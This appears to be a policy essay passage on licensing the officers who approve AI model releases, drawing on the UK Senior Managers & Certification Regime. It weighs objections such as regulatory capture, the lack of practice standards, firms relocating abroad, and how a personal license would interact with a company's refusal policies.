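The government is now loosening the regime. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) aims to halve the administrative burden, remove the yearly certification of staff from the statute, and let firms fill some senior posts by notifying regulators instead of seeking approval. In October, regulators proposed a significant cut in the number of roles that need enhanced checks, according to the Bank of England's *Regulators unveil plans to simplify Senior Manager and Certification Regime* (2026). Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* worry that unsuitable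 people might get through. Managers would still be personally accountable once in post. But the reforms show that companies that can't change a rule themselves can still ask a government that wants economic growth to change it.

### Objections to licensing AI developers' staff

Licensing boards often protect their own profession. North Carolina's dental board, made up mostly of dentists, told teeth whiteners who weren't dentists to stop, and in 2015 the US Supreme Court held that the board was not automatically immune from antitrust law. An AI board would need experts, many of whom work for a handful of companies with an interest in rules that small rivals can't afford to follow. Sharma would add members of the public to the board. Her stronger argument is that a personal license helps competition because an engineer can take it to a start-up, whereas licensing companies or models favors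 the biggest companies. Licensing only the officers who approve releases at the largest developers would harm competition even less, since small companies would need no license.

It is also doubtful that AI developers could police one another. In *Licensing AI Engineers*, Schneier (2024) wasn't sure licensing was feasible yet. One of his readers pointed out that doctors and lawyers work in local communities where people know them, while AI developers cluster in a few places, seldom meet the public and have reasons to work in secret. A government regulator like the FCA would suit them better than a self-governing profession.

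Licensing is also difficult because the field has no settled standard of practice. Choi (2024), in *AI Malpractice*, finds little agreement on what the people who build AI systems owe the public. Sharma replies that doctors also use drugs they don't fully understand, and that professions develop standards partly because they have to enforce them. The objection matters less for refusals, because a board doesn't need a complete theory of good AI engineering to punish someone for approving a model that gives instructions for a nerve agent. The objection would matter a lot for a rule against "harmful surveillance."

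Sharma argues that one person can be held responsible for a model even though a large team builds it and no one can check everything. The precedent is the Hyatt Regency collapse, after which the engineer whose seal was on the design had to answer for all of it. A closer example is the British bank TSB, which botched a move to a new computer system in 2018 and locked customers out of their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. They also fined its chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not making sure the main supplier was ready. So a regulator can hold one executive responsible for a failure involving many people and an outside company, although Abarca's fine was small.

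Holding one person responsible gets harder as AI does more of the work. *The Mills Review* expects the British regime to work well while AI advises and humans decide, but to come under strain once AI acts by itself and humans only watch. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) raises the related question of what a signature on professional work certifies when the signer didn't produce it. One option it suggests is to make license holders strictly liable for any AI output they sign, however careful they were. An AI company's release officer might accept strict liability for a short list of refusals, but is unlikely to accept it for everything a model does.

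Companies could also move abroad. A country with a large market can respond by requiring a license to sell there, wherever the engineers work. Britain is trying this with cryptocurrency firms. Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) reports that the FCA expects their heads of compliance and anti-money-laundering officers to be based in the UK. This fails if a developer can do without the market, or if the customer it is forbidden to serve is abroad. Personal liability may drive away people as well as firms, and some people told the Treasury that the British regime deters candidates, particularly Americans.

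Some evidence supports the objection about junior staff. British firms reported more than 15,000 breaches of the conduct rules between 2022 and 2024, and only 96, or 0.6 percent, concerned senior managers, according to McNulty, in *Number of FCA complaints about bosses 'suspiciously' low*. A low share is expected because there are far fewer senior managers than other staff, but the firms do the reporting, and compliance chiefs told McNulty that companies' own disciplinary processes may hide misconduct at the top. An AI law could reduce this risk by licensing only the person with final authority, forbidding her to delegate the approval, and letting any employee complain directly to the board.

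### A personal license on top of a company rule

A company's refusal policy covers every copy of its model, and a license could give one person inside the company a reason to defend that policy. This would work only if the licensing board's rules contained the same refusal. When OpenAI deleted its ban on military use in 2024, a licensed officer could have done nothing about it unless her licensing board had adopted a similar ban. If it had, she would still have been bound by the board's ban after OpenAI changed its policy.

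Corporate devices could in turn protect the officer from being replaced. Anthropic's charter could require the Long-Term Benefit Trust's consent before the company dismissed her. A regulator could make any successor wait 60 days before approving something she had refused. The delay would give the board time to ask why she had left, and a customer in a hurry might go elsewhere.

The combination could also backfire. Like Holden Karnofsky at Anthropic, an officer with her career at stake would feel pressure to decide that a burdensome rule didn't apply, or she might avoid asking whether it did. Tests by outsiders would make that harder. She might also become too cautious, since she would be penalized for a bad approval but get little credit for a good one. A researcher whose vaccine work she had blocked should be able to appeal to someone outside the company who wouldn't profit from the sale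 or risk losing a license.
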